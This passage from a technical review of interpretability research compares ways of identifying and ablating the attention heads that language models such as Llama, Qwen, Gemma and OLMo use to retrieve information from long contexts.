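Zhang and colleagues selected heads with 70 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark of long chat histories. They then used these heads for search, ranking passages by the attention they receive from the question. Because a head may give a passage high attention whatever the question is, they subtracted the attention the passage gets when the question is just "N/A". The table gives the percentage of relevant passages that different sets of heads found in the rest of LongMemEval. Each set has 16 heads, except the one that includes every head.

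| Heads used for the search | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Random heads | 59.8 | 57.2 |
| All heads | 73.2 | 67.1 |
| Retrieval score, needle test | 81.5 | 70.7 |
| QRscore, needle test | 83.4 | 79.7 |
| QRscore, LongMemEval | 85.6 | 83.2 |

The last three rows separate the effect of the formula from that of realistic data. In Qwen, changing the formula adds 9 points and changing the data adds another 3.5. In Llama, the two changes add about 2 points each. For comparison, Stella, a model built for document search, found 63.9%. Llama did more than 10% better when it answered from the passages selected by its own heads than from the full chat history.

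This comparison somewhat favours QRHead, because the search ranks passages by the same kind of attention that QRscore selects for. Disabling heads gives a fairer comparison. When Zhang and colleagues disabled the top 32 QRHeads in Llama-3.1-8B, the model failed the needle test almost completely. Disabling the top 32 heads by retrieval score did much less damage, even though those heads had been selected on the needle test. In Qwen2.5-7B, disabling QRHeads was clearly more damaging at 16 heads, but the difference was smaller at 32. Zhang and colleagues say they do not fully understand why their heads work better. Perhaps attention from the question helps select the passage to copy from, and several other heads can then do the copying.

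*DySCO* (2026), which adjusts attention while a model generates text, adopted QRHead because its heads worked well across many tasks. *HeadMem* uses a similar score but has the model process the question without the text, then compares the question's query vectors with keys stored earlier. When *HeadMem* instead took the query vectors from the last token of the prompt, the heads it selected were far worse at search, however many it used.

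In Llama-3.1-8B, the two heads with the highest *HeadMem* scores are in layer 2. A head that early has little processed information to use, so it is more likely to match words than meanings. The results of tests for induction heads are consistent with this. On repeated random sequences, the 16 selected heads had an average induction score of 0.195, against 0.023 for the rest. When a word from the question also appeared in the text, the selected heads gave 8.99% of their attention to the token right after it, against 0.38% for other heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, the selected heads attended to the matching word itself, so heads that score high on the same measure can search in somewhat different ways.

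### How far the scores agree

Bayram compared the top heads under the one-pass proxy with the top heads under the copy score, measuring agreement as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Agreement was 22% for Qwen2.5-7B and 47% for OLMo-2-7B. If each list has 58 heads, 22% means they share 21, a little over a third of each list. Chance would give about four. At 47%, the lists share almost two thirds of their heads.

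The comparison used only 30 prompts of 1,024 tokens, so some of the disagreement may be sampling noise. In a separate run, agreement was even lower for Qwen, at 14%, and was 36% for Mistral-7B. Rounding errors are not the cause, because the lists agreed at 95% when Bayram ran the proxy on OLMo-2-7B at two levels of numerical precision.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap in Llama-3.1-8B, where QRHead and the retrieval score share 8 of their top 32 heads and 32 of their top 64. Changing the questions while keeping the same score made much less difference, at least when the questions were of the same kind. They selected heads with three separate sets of 128 questions from the Natural Questions dataset, and any two of the resulting lists shared 51 to 53 of their top 64 heads. In Qwen2.5-7B the range was 50 to 57.

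Low agreement can arise even if every score is valid, because the scores measure attention at different positions. A model may use some heads to find the needle from the question and others to copy it into the answer. "The retrieval heads of Qwen2.5-7B" is therefore an incomplete description without the name of the score. A claim about retrieval heads is safer if it holds for more than one list of heads, so Bayram repeated the main experiments with heads from the copy score.

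The number of retrieval heads varies, as the lists do. In Bayram's experiments, it ranged from 81 to 95 in OLMo-2-7B, depending on the context lengths and the random seed. In Llama-2-7B, three seeds gave 42, 36 and 33. The count also depends on the threshold, so Bayram compares models by disabling the same fraction of each model's list instead of the same number of heads.

The largest difference comes from OLMo-2's training checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Bayram counted about 100 retrieval heads in the checkpoints from roughly the first 2 trillion tokens and between 300 and 449 in most of the later ones, several times as many as in the released model. Either the last part of training removed most of those heads or the two counts are not comparable.

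Shared key vectors turned out not to inflate the count of retrieval heads much. In many current models, several heads use the same keys, so a whole group might attend to the needle together and be counted several times. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has seven heads per group, Bayram found that groups with any retrieval heads had 2.1 on average, and fewer than 4% of those groups consisted entirely of retrieval heads. Heads with the same keys still attend to different places because their queries differ.

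### What attention scores miss

All of these scores measure only what a head reads. If a head attends to "123" while the model generates "123", the attention weights don't show whether the head copied it. Gema and colleagues mention copy-suppression heads, which McDougall and colleagues described in 2023. These heads work against the copying of tokens. If one attended to "123" in the needle just before the model generated it, the head would meet both conditions of the retrieval score while making "123" less likely.

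The retrieval score can also miss heads that help. In the NoLiMa example from the previous section, a head might attend to "Semper Opera House" and write "Yuki". It would get no credit because the attended and generated tokens differ. QRscore would credit the head if it attended there from the question, but would give the same credit to a head that read "Semper Opera House" and wrote nothing useful.

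Even a head that writes the right number may not affect the answer. Several heads may write the same number, so the model would still answer correctly if any one of them were removed, or a later layer may cancel what the head wrote. An attention score is computed at the head's own layer, so it reflects neither case. Wu and colleagues therefore also disabled the top-scoring heads, which damaged retrieval far more than disabling random ones.

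Attention weights at the answer position also don't show why a head attends to the needle. An induction head depends on the output of a head in an earlier layer, computed while the model processes the prompt. At the answer position, that earlier head attends to the previous token, which is usually not in the needle, so its retrieval score can be zero.

The two-step route that Bick and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B would be hard to detect for the same reason. The gather head acts before the model starts to answer. The aggregate head acts at the answer position, but it attends to a newline while the model generates "84", so the attended token doesn't match the generated one. The retrieval score would therefore not count either head's part in the route, although disabling either one lowers the model's accuracy.

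## Scoring attention heads by what they write

Two heads can attend equally strongly to "Semper Opera House" in the NoLiMa needle even though only one writes "Yuki". Any score computed from attention weights alone will be the same for both.

Weighting attention by vector length, as Elhage and colleagues do, captures part of the difference. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) applied such a measure to BERT, an early language model whose heads gave a lot of attention to the marker that separates two passages. The more attention the marker received, the shorter its vector tended to be (a rank correlation of -0.69), so it contributed little. Length measures how much a head writes but not which token it favours, so a long vector could support 54321 just as well as 12345.

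### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution also accounts for the vector's direction. If we ignore the final normalisation, the dot product of a head's output with the unembedding row for "Yuki" is the amount the head adds directly to Yuki's logit.

A head's score can be negative. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small picks the right name to complete a sentence, found a few heads in the final layers that raise the correct name's logit and two that strongly lower it.

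A head's output is a sum over source positions, so an experimenter can also measure how much each part of the prompt contributes through each head. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) adds up these contributions over stretches of a prompt to compare two sources of input. Gema and colleagues use the same idea to compare the needle with the rest of the text.

### Logit-Contribution Scoring

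They call their method Logit-Contribution Scoring, or LOCOS. It starts with the output that a head writes at answer position $t$ from source position $j$, and takes the dot product of this output with $\mathbf{u}$, the unembedding row of the token that is correct at that step. Leaving out the labels for the head and layer, the contribution is

$$\phi_{t,j} = \alpha_{t,j}\,\bigl(\mathbf{u} \cdot W_O \mathbf{v}_{t,j}\bigr)$$

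The result is the attention weight times the amount that the head would add to the answer's logit if it gave that position all its attention. Gema and colleagues illustrate this with two heads that read "Eiffel Tower" when the answer is "Yuki":

| Head | Attention to "Eiffel Tower" | Added to Yuki's logit per unit of attention | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | About 0 | 0.30 × 0 = 0 |
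| B | 0.08 | 16.25 | 0.08 × 16.25 = 1.3 |

Head A attends almost four times as strongly as head B, but its output is at right angles to the direction for "Yuki", so it contributes nothing in that direction. LOCOS therefore ranks B higher, although a score based on attention would rank A higher.

The next step is to add up the contributions from the needle and compare them with those from the rest of the text. Because the rest is much longer, LOCOS scales its sum down to the length of the needle. For a needle of $n$ tokens and $N_t$ positions in all,

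$$\Phi_t^{+} = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{needle}} \phi_{t,j}, \qquad \Phi_t^{-} = \frac{n}{N_t - n}\sum_{j \,\notin\, \text{needle}} \phi_{t,j}$$

The head's score is the average difference over the set $\mathcal{A}$ of all steps, in all successful trials, at which the model produces a correct answer token:

$$S = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{A}} \left(\Phi_t^{+} - \Phi_t^{-}\right)$$

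In a second example, a 12-token needle sits in a context of 3,000 tokens. The needle tokens add 4.7 to Yuki's logit, and the other 2,988 tokens add 58.3, or an average of 0.23 per 12 tokens. This step therefore adds about 4.5 (4.7 − 0.23) to the head's score. The needle adds about 20 times as much per token as the rest of the context, but the rest adds about 12 times as much in total. A head can therefore score high even when most of its effect comes from outside the needle, because the score compares the needle with an average stretch of the same length.

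The subtraction removes heads that raise the answer's logit equally from every position, for example because the answer is a common word. It doesn't remove a head that reads the needle and raises the logits of all names equally, which would not help the model choose Yuki. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) avoids this problem by projecting each head's output onto the difference between two unembedding rows, so equal increases cancel. In the magic-number task, the difference would be the row for "123" minus the row for "543".

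### Disabling the top heads

Gema and colleagues scored the heads of six models: Qwen3 with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Gemma-3 with 12 and 27 billion, and OLMo-3.1 with 32 billion. They used NoLiMa questions at ten depths and ten lengths from 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. These are short contexts, and other heads may matter in longer ones. All six models are plain transformers, so the results may not carry over to hybrids such as Kimi K3.

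They then disabled the highest-scoring heads on 800 other NoLiMa prompts by replacing each head's query vector with an average one, so that the query no longer depended on the prompt. A head disabled this way still writes an output. For this reason, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, criticise interventions on the query and remove the head's output instead.

ROUGE-L measured success by the longest sequence of words that the output shares with the correct answer, from 0 for none to 1 for a full match. The intact Qwen3-8B scored 0.401. The table shows its scores after disabling heads chosen in different ways.

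| How the heads were chosen | 5 heads disabled | 50 heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Retrieval score, plain needle test | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Retrieval score, NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Disabling random heads left ROUGE-L between 0.358 and 0.402, no matter how many were disabled. Disabling the top 50 LOCOS heads also brought ROUGE-L close to zero in four of the other five models. In the fifth, Qwen3-32B, the score fell to 0.077.

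The retrieval score works poorly on NoLiMa partly because it depends on matching tokens. The best head's score fell from 0.97 on the plain needle test to 0.03 on NoLiMa, which Gema and colleagues attribute to heads that read one token while the model generates another. Needle length may also contribute, since a head that perfectly copies a two-token name from a 12-token needle scores only 0.17, but 0.03 is far below 0.17.

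The comparison doesn't include QRscore, which also gives credit to heads that read a relevant passage without copying from it. LOCOS clearly improves on the copy-based score, but these results don't show how it compares with the best attention score.

### How much the writing part adds

LOCOS measures what a head writes, but it also replaces token matching with a comparison between the needle and the rest of the text. To separate the two changes, Gema and colleagues replaced $\phi$ with the attention weight $\alpha$ and kept the other formulas the same. If a head wrote the same amount towards the answer from every position, this attention-only score would equal LOCOS up to a constant.

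On Qwen3-8B, disabling the 50 heads ranked highest by the attention-only score reduced ROUGE-L to 0.148. Among scores computed on NoLiMa, comparing the needle with the rest of the text accounts for the drop from 0.337 to 0.148, more than half of the improvement, and measuring what the heads write accounts for the remaining drop to zero.

The benefit of measuring the output varies between models. In Qwen3-32B, disabling 50 heads selected with LOCOS left performance at 0.077, compared with 0.346 for heads selected with the attention-only score. LOCOS was also better on Gemma-3-12B, and the two were about equal on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1. The attention-only score was better on Gemma-3-27B, where disabling 20 heads left performance at 0.118, compared with 0.369 for LOCOS. It was still better at 50 heads. Gema and colleagues conclude that measuring the output mainly makes head selection more reliable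 across models.

Park and colleagues found a similar gap between reading and writing in four models that process images as well as text. They ranked heads by how well their attention picked out the image a question was about, and again by how well a small network trained on each head's output could identify that image. Only 35 to 47 heads were in the top 100 of both rankings. Disabling these shared heads lowered accuracy most consistently, while disabling heads that were in the top 100 only for their output did little more than disabling random heads. Evidently, a head's output can contain information that the model doesn't use. LOCOS is stricter because it requires the output to point towards the answer token itself.

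### Circularity and specificity

LOCOS selects heads that raise the answer's logit, so disabling them should lower that logit whether or not they retrieve anything. Gema and colleagues tested this objection by disabling the heads with the lowest scores. The 50 lowest scores are negative in every model, which the researchers interpret as a large contribution to the answer from outside the needle. Disabling these 50 heads left ROUGE-L near its original level.

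This control is weaker than it looks, because a head also gets a negative score if it reads the needle and lowers the answer's logit, as a copy-suppression head would. There is no reason to expect the model to do worse without such a head. A stricter control would disable heads that add as much to the answer's logit as the top LOCOS heads do, but mainly by reading tokens outside the needle.

Tasks with nothing to retrieve provide better evidence. Gema and colleagues asked the models which country a city belongs to, 100 questions about popular facts, and sums such as 47 + 23. Disabling the top LOCOS heads left accuracy near its original level, so a model does not need these heads for every answer. They also subtracted the relative loss on these tasks from the relative loss on NoLiMa, so a value of 1 would mean that the model had lost all retrieval ability and nothing else. LOCOS reached the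 highest peak on this measure in all six models.

Disabling the same heads also reduced performance on the plain needle test in five of the six models, although by less than on NoLiMa's non-literal questions. Some of the heads probably deliver the answer in both tasks.

Gema and colleagues also tested the effect of disabling the top 50 heads on two benchmarks they had not used to score the heads. MuSiQue asks questions that require facts from several paragraphs. BABILong hides a simple story in a long text and asks, for example, where a football is after several characters have carried it. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong.

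The results for the other models were less clear. Disabling LOCOS heads caused the largest loss in six of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and a loss of at least 0.10 in eight. Disabling random heads changed the score by more than 0.05 in only one. On MuSiQue, heads chosen by the retrieval score mattered more than LOCOS heads in both Gemma models and in OLMo-3.1, perhaps because questions with several steps involve a lot of literal copying. On BABILong, disabling the heads chosen by the retrieval score slightly improved three models, while disabling LOCOS heads made all six worse.

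### The direct-path assumption

LOCOS assumes that a head's output reaches the unembedding unchanged, so it ignores what later layers do with that output. A later head may amplify or cancel it, and an MLP block may turn a vector that has nothing to do with "Yuki" into one that favours the name. The final normalisation matters less because it rescales all the heads' contributions at a given step by roughly the same factor, which hardly changes their ranking.

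The projection estimates a component's direct effect fairly well. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) compared it with an intervention that changes only the direct path from a component to the logits, and the results were largely similar except in magnitude. But the direct effect can be a poor guide to the total effect. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) studied Chinchilla, a large language model, answering multiple-choice questions and found that the components' total effect tracked their direct effect "only somewhat".

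*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Janiak, Rager and colleagues, 2023) describes a case in which the projection is misleading. In a four-layer model, six heads in layer 2 erase about 90% of what one head in layer 0 (the first layer) writes. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that some components might clear space in the residual stream in this way. When the model completed "either on the top or on the" with "bottom", direct logit attribution credited the layer-0 head with favouring "bottom" over "top". The head's apparent contribution hardly changed when Janiak and colleagues fed it unrelated text, so it wasn't using the prompt to choose the word.

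LOCOS counts only what heads write at the answer positions, so, like the retrieval score, it would miss the gather head that Bick and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B. Unlike the retrieval score, it could detect the aggregate head if the experimenter counts the newline as part of the needle.

### Why the top heads are in late layers

The direct-path assumption could also bias the score towards late layers. Few layers remain to process a late head's output, so it must be in a form that the unembedding can use. An early head can write in a form that later layers convert into the answer, and the projection then underestimates its contribution. The top LOCOS heads are late in four of the six models. The table gives the range of layers that contain the ten highest-scoring groups of heads, where the heads in a group share keys and values.

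| Model | Layers with the top ten groups | Number of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29 to 34 | 36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30 to 38 | 40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 54 to 62 | 64 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 41 to 53 | 62 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 27 to 57 | 64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0 to 47 | 48 |

To check for bias, Gema and colleagues recomputed the scores for Gemma-3-27B with a tuned lens, which uses one linear map per layer, trained to predict the model's final output from the residual stream at that layer. This corrects for what later layers typically do, as far as a linear map can. The high scores stayed between layers 35 and 60, and only two new heads stood out, both in layer 11. In this model, at least, ignoring the linear effects of later layers does not explain most of the concentration of high scores in late layers.

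The correction only partly explained why the attention-only score had done better on Gemma-3-27B. The tuned-lens ranking closed much of the gap when many heads were disabled, but the original LOCOS ranking did more damage than either alternative when only a few were. In this model, where heads attend seems to predict their importance better than any linear estimate of what they write, for reasons that are still unclear.

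Gema and colleagues also patched heads in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, because activation patching can capture nonlinear effects in the MLP blocks that a tuned lens can't. They removed or scrambled the needle, copied in one head's output from the intact run, and measured how much the correct answer gained on its strongest competitor. The ten most important heads were again late, in layers 22 to 35 of Qwen3-8B and 35 to 45 of Gemma-3-12B. However, only two of the ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B were also in the LOCOS top ten. That overlap is larger than chance would give but too small to treat the LOCOS list as a list of individually important heads. Gema and colleagues regard the top heads as important collectively.

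The agreement on late layers is limited evidence, because this form of patching, like LOCOS, tends to miss heads that help later heads find the needle. Such heads have little effect in a run with no needle. Both methods therefore favour heads that write the answer, and neither shows where the model finds the needle.

LOCOS finds several top heads in layer 0 of Gemma-3-12B, but patching finds none. Gema and colleagues suggest that the high scores may be an artefact of the direct-path assumption, or that other heads make up for the loss of any single one. The first explanation is more likely, because a layer-0 head computes its query from the current token alone, before any attention has brought in the question, so what the question asks can't direct the head's attention to the needle.

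Patching is not a perfect standard either. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) prefers logit attribution for finding the heads that resolve a conflict between examples in a prompt, because patching a head that detects the conflict makes the conflict disappear, which can make that head seem to have resolved it. But *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of a transformer that fits formulas to data, found that direct logit attribution selected many more components than patching did and gave no clear cut-off. LOCOS has no natural cut-off either. On Qwen3-8B, disabling the top five heads lowers the ROUGE-L score by a fifth, so the total collapse when 50 are disabled depends on many heads further down the list.

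Patching needs an extra run of the model for every head in every trial, so it takes about a hundred times as much compute as LOCOS. Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, include indirect effects with less compute. They trace the sources of the answer's logit backwards through all the layers in one pass, so a head can get credit for output that later layers transform. They select the heads that contribute much more when the model answers from a document than when it answers from memory. Disabling 20 of these heads in Llama-3.1-8B reduced recall about as much as disabling 100 heads chosen by attention. However, it also made answers from memory worse, probably because some of the selected heads process the instructions in the prompt.

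## Removing heads and layers to test whether retrieval needs them

A head may read 12345 and raise its logit even though the model would answer correctly without that head. To test whether the model needs the head, an experimenter disables it and asks the question again. This is called ablation, and experimenters can also ablate whole layers or a few dimensions inside a head. How to interpret a drop in accuracy depends on what replaces the disabled part and on what else the experimenter removes for comparison.

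### What to put in place of a head's output

The simplest choice is to set the head's output to zero, which researchers often call masking the head. Mean ablation instead replaces the output with its average over a set of reference prompts. To compare the two, split the output of head $h$ on a prompt $x$ into that average and a remainder:

$$\mathbf{o}_h(x) = \boldsymbol{\mu}_h + \boldsymbol{\delta}_h(x)$$

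Zeroing removes both terms. Mean ablation keeps $\boldsymbol{\mu}_h$ and removes only $\boldsymbol{\delta}_h(x)$, the part that depends on the prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value and need not be neutral for the model. After zeroing, a model may fail because later layers receive a vector unlike any from training, rather than because the number is missing.

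Mean ablation deletes the information that varies across the reference prompts and keeps whatever is constant, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. If every reference prompt contains 12345, the average output of a copying head contains 12345 too, and the ablated head still supplies the answer. The number therefore has to vary across the reference prompts. Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on a single other prompt. If that prompt contains 54321, the head pushes the model towards the wrong number, which can hurt accuracy more than setting the head's output to zero would.

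*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads that emerge when models learn to reason, tried mean ablation and found that it often barely distinguished one group of heads from another. It therefore set the heads' outputs to zero instead, and treated a large effect only as evidence that the model needs the heads "under complete removal". The same caution applies to most experiments on retrieval heads, because they also remove the heads' output entirely.

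Researchers can also disable only the reading part. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) tests one attention layer at a time by setting its query and key weights to zero. Every comparison then gives the same score, so each head still writes but spreads its attention evenly over the text instead of selecting a position.

The last choice is where in the prompt to intervene. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) zeroes a head at every position, which also removes anything the head writes early in the text for later layers to use. Zeroing the head only at the answer position leaves that information in place, so it would miss a gather head. But Michalak explains in *Exploring Retrieval in Hybrid SSM-Transformers* that intervening throughout the prompt has side effects. Every later layer computes its keys and values from altered vectors, and the model reuses those cached keys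 and values for each answer token.

### Controls

The usual experiment ranks the heads by some score, disables the top $k$, and repeats this for larger $k$. If accuracy drops, there are several explanations besides the interesting one:

| Control | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|
| Disable the same number of random heads | Losing that many heads breaks the model, whichever they are |
| Take the random heads from the same layers | Those layers are fragile, whichever of their heads are missing |
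| Test on new needles | The heads matter only for the prompts that selected them |
| Measure unrelated abilities | The model can no longer do anything well |

Same-layer controls matter because high-scoring heads tend to cluster in a few layers. Disabling 50 of them may remove much of those layers, while disabling 50 heads drawn from the whole model removes only one or two per layer.

A same-layer control can be impossible to build when the list of heads is long. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), disabling 443 of the 1,024 heads in Pythia-2.8B destroyed 97.1% of the model's ability to continue repeated sequences. The group included more than half of the heads in 17 layers, so those layers had too few other heads for a separate control. The closest same-layer control shared 222 heads with the group and destroyed 90.5%. A control of the same size from the remaining heads destroyed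 only 2.9%, but it came from different layers.

### Masking the top retrieval heads

Wu and colleagues masked heads in order of retrieval score, highest first, and tested the models on needles they had not used for scoring. Llama-2-7B-80K scored 63.6 with the top 20 heads masked, compared with 94.7 with 20 random heads masked. With the top 50 retrieval heads masked, about 5% of all heads, every model they tested scored below 50.

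The models gave partial answers before they failed completely. For example, a model might mention the sandwich but not Dolores Park. This typically began once the heads with scores above 0.4 were masked, which in Llama-2-7B-80K means roughly the top ten. With more heads masked, the models invented answers, such as going to the beach or visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. Wu and colleagues think the answers were partial because each head holds a small piece of the needle. Their attention records fit this explanation, since some heads respond to the whole sentence and others only to a phrase such as "in Dolores Park".

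They also say that masking affects factual accuracy and not fluency. That holds for the beach answer, but fluency also seems to suffer in their examples with the top 100 heads masked. When asked to paraphrase one sentence about a forest with murmuring trees, the model wrote that "murmurous shapes say colossal tales". With 100 random heads masked instead, it still paraphrased the sentence reasonably well. The input was a single sentence, so the top 100 heads must do more than find facts in long texts.

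Bayram found a sharper drop in accuracy in OLMo-2-7B. Zeroing the outputs of 87 retrieval heads lowered accuracy from 1.00 to 0.00, averaged over prompts of 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens with 50 samples at each length. Zeroing 87 heads chosen at random from the rest left it at 1.00. In Qwen2.5-7B, zeroing 58 retrieval heads lowered accuracy to 0.58, while zeroing 58 random heads did not lower it.

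Part of the contrast with Wu and colleagues comes from the scoring. Bayram counts an answer as correct only if it matches the five-character code exactly, so an answer with four correct characters scores zero. Bayram says this makes the result nearly all-or-nothing by construction. Masking random heads can also weaken retrieval while accuracy stays at 1.00, and only a logit difference would show that loss.

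The milder effect in Qwen has at least two possible explanations. The model may have more heads that can take over, or Bayram's list may have missed some of the heads that matter. The second explanation is plausible because the list for this model differed greatly from the one based on the stricter copy score.

### Retrieval heads that change from token to token

Wu and colleagues masked the same heads throughout an answer. Lin and colleagues instead looked at which heads copy at each token, treating a head as active at a step if that step counts towards its retrieval score. Their needle was "The magic word is" followed by a random 36-character identifier (a UUID), which changed with every trial.

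| Model | Heads active per step, on average | Heads active at least once | All heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.0 | 238 | 1,024 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.7 | 149 | 672 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.2 | 415 | 1,152 |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.2 | 172 | 1,600 |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.1 | 176 | 768 |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap between the heads active at consecutive steps (the number active at both steps divided by the number active at either) was 0.28. If 13 heads are active at each step, about six of them are also active at the next.

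Lin and colleagues also compared the active heads with a static list of the heads that copy most often on average. The overlap was 0.35 with the top 20 static heads and 0.12 with the top 100. With 13 heads active, the overlap with a list of 100 can't exceed 0.13, so a value of 0.12 means that nearly all the active heads were on the list. The overlap is also close to its maximum in the other four models, though a little less so in Qwen3-8B. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that even a longer static list leaves most of the active heads out. Most of the 238 heads must therefore be active only rarely, and the heads active at any one time must come mostly from a group of about 100.

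To test whether the active heads matter, Lin and colleagues ran every step twice. In the first pass, the model predicted a token as usual, and they recorded which heads were active and discarded the token. In the second pass, they masked those heads and had the model predict again. For comparison, they masked the same number, on average, of top static heads or random heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, masking the active heads made retrieval fail at almost every needle depth and context length, while masking static or random heads made it fail at only some of them.

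They then varied the number of masked heads using a 5,000-token haystack, with 20 runs at each setting. When they masked at least five active heads, an average of 4.5 to 7 previously inactive heads among the top 20 static heads became active. Accuracy still fell, from 1.0 with no heads masked to 0.0 with 20.

Under heavy masking, retrieval often collapsed partway through the answer and no head was active afterwards, so Lin and colleagues recorded the highest count of replacement heads at any step of each run. The count is therefore a peak rather than a typical value. An answer counts as correct only if it contains the whole identifier. A masked model that copied each of 20 tokens correctly 80% of the time would get the whole identifier right in only about 1% of trials, so a model with zero accuracy may still copy many tokens correctly.

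### Choosing heads after seeing the answer

Lin and colleagues call the active heads irreplaceable, but they select those heads with hindsight, masking a head only if it attended to the right token at that step. The static list stays the same at every step, so some of its heads are attending elsewhere when masked.

Hindsight inflates the gap between the active heads and the static ones, but it does not explain why retrieval collapsed when the active heads were masked. If those heads had merely accompanied the answer without contributing to it, masking them would have changed nothing.

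A model could have 30 interchangeable copying heads, of which a random 13 attend to the right token at any step. Masking those 13 would stop all copying at that step, while masking a fixed set of 13 would hit about six of the active heads and leave about seven working. The first mask would disrupt copying far more, even though no head has a special role.

A result from Lin and colleagues partly answers the objection. For HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, they scored each head by the share of its attention that went to the supporting facts, leaving out the attention sink and the most recent tokens. This score doesn't use the generated token, so the selection no longer depends on a correct output. Masking the heads that scored high at each step still hurt performance much more than masking static heads. However, the selection still favours heads that are attending to the evidence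 when they are masked.

A fairer test would choose the heads before the step begins. That may be feasible, because the model's final hidden state is strongly correlated with which heads will be active later. The leading correlation was 0.97 for the same step, 0.93 for the next and 0.92 for the one after. Lin and colleagues trained a small network to identify the active heads from the hidden state, but only for the same step, after those heads had already run.

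They used a network of this kind to choose heads for selecting passages. Five heads at a time picked out parts of a HotpotQA context, and the model answered from those parts alone. With Llama-3.1-8B, heads chosen again at each step gave an F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer) of 0.56, against 0.51 for five fixed heads. With 10 or 20 heads, the advantage shrank to between 0.01 and 0.02, and in Llama-3.2-3B the fixed heads did better. Knowing which heads are currently active is useful, but it mattered much less here than in the masking experiment.

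### Removing the slowest-rotating dimensions

Ablation can also remove part of a head. Many current models tell heads where tokens are through rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which acts on the query and key vectors. It divides a head's 128 dimensions into 64 pairs, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Because it turns queries and keys alike, their dot product depends only on the distance between the two tokens:

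$$\mathbf{q}_t^{\top}\mathbf{k}_j = \sum_{i=0}^{63} |\mathbf{q}^{(i)}|\,|\mathbf{k}^{(i)}|\cos\bigl(\varphi_i + (t-j)\,\omega_i\bigr), \qquad \omega_i = b^{-2i/128}$$

Here $\varphi_i$ is the angle between the two arrows of pair $i$ before rotation, $\omega_i$ is the pair's speed, and $b$ is a constant called the base, which is 500,000 in OLMo-2. The fastest pair makes a full turn about every six tokens, while the slowest would need about 2.6 million tokens.

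Chiang and Yogatama (2025), in *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, reasoned that fast pairs should be useless for long-distance retrieval. If the needle can be anywhere, a fast pair may have turned to any angle, so it raises the match at some distances and lowers it at others. They tested this on questions with 20 documents, one of which contained the answer, and masked dimensions only in heads that attended heavily to the documents. The table shows accuracy averaged over answers in the first, tenth and last document.

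| Dimensions masked | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
| 32 fastest | 53.4 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| 32 slowest | 15.2 | 36.6 | 0.6 |

In Llama, the effect of masking the 16 slowest dimensions depended on how far the answer was from the question. Accuracy fell from 60.5% to 13.8% when the answer was in the first document, but did not fall when it was in the last, right before the question. In Qwen, accuracy fell to about 20% wherever the answer was.

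Bayram repeated the experiment with the needle task and added random dimensions as a control. The intervention covered the 30 highest-scoring heads of OLMo-2-7B at once, in prompts of 4,096 tokens:

| Dimensions zeroed in each head | Accuracy, slowest dimensions | Accuracy, random dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.985 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.885 | 1.00 |
| 32 | 0.175 | 0.98 |
| 48 | 0.115 | 0.87 |
| 64 | 0.070 | 0.375 |

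Zeroing the slowest 32 of the 128 dimensions cuts recall to about 0.18, while zeroing 32 random dimensions hardly reduces it. In further controls, Bayram zeroed the 16 fastest dimensions or the 16 slowest in other heads from the same layers, and neither had any effect. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by only 0.9%. In Qwen2.5-7B the same intervention was less specific. Recall fell to 0.31, but perplexity rose by 10% and recall in the same-layer control also fell, to 0.92.

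The size of the effect depends on how many heads the experimenter treats. In Qwen2.5-14B, recall fell by 0.045 when Bayram treated 30% of the retrieval heads, by 0.585 at 50% and by 0.975 at 100%. Someone who stopped at 30% might have concluded that slow dimensions don't matter in this model.

When Bayram treated half of the heads on the attention-based list in Mistral-7B, recall fell by 0.205. Treating supposedly unrelated heads from the same layers, as a control, reduced recall more, to 0.585. When the heads were chosen by copy score instead, recall fell to zero and the control stayed at 1.00. The attention-based list had apparently left important retrieval heads in the control group, so a control made of "non-retrieval heads" is reliable only if the score used to sort the heads is accurate.

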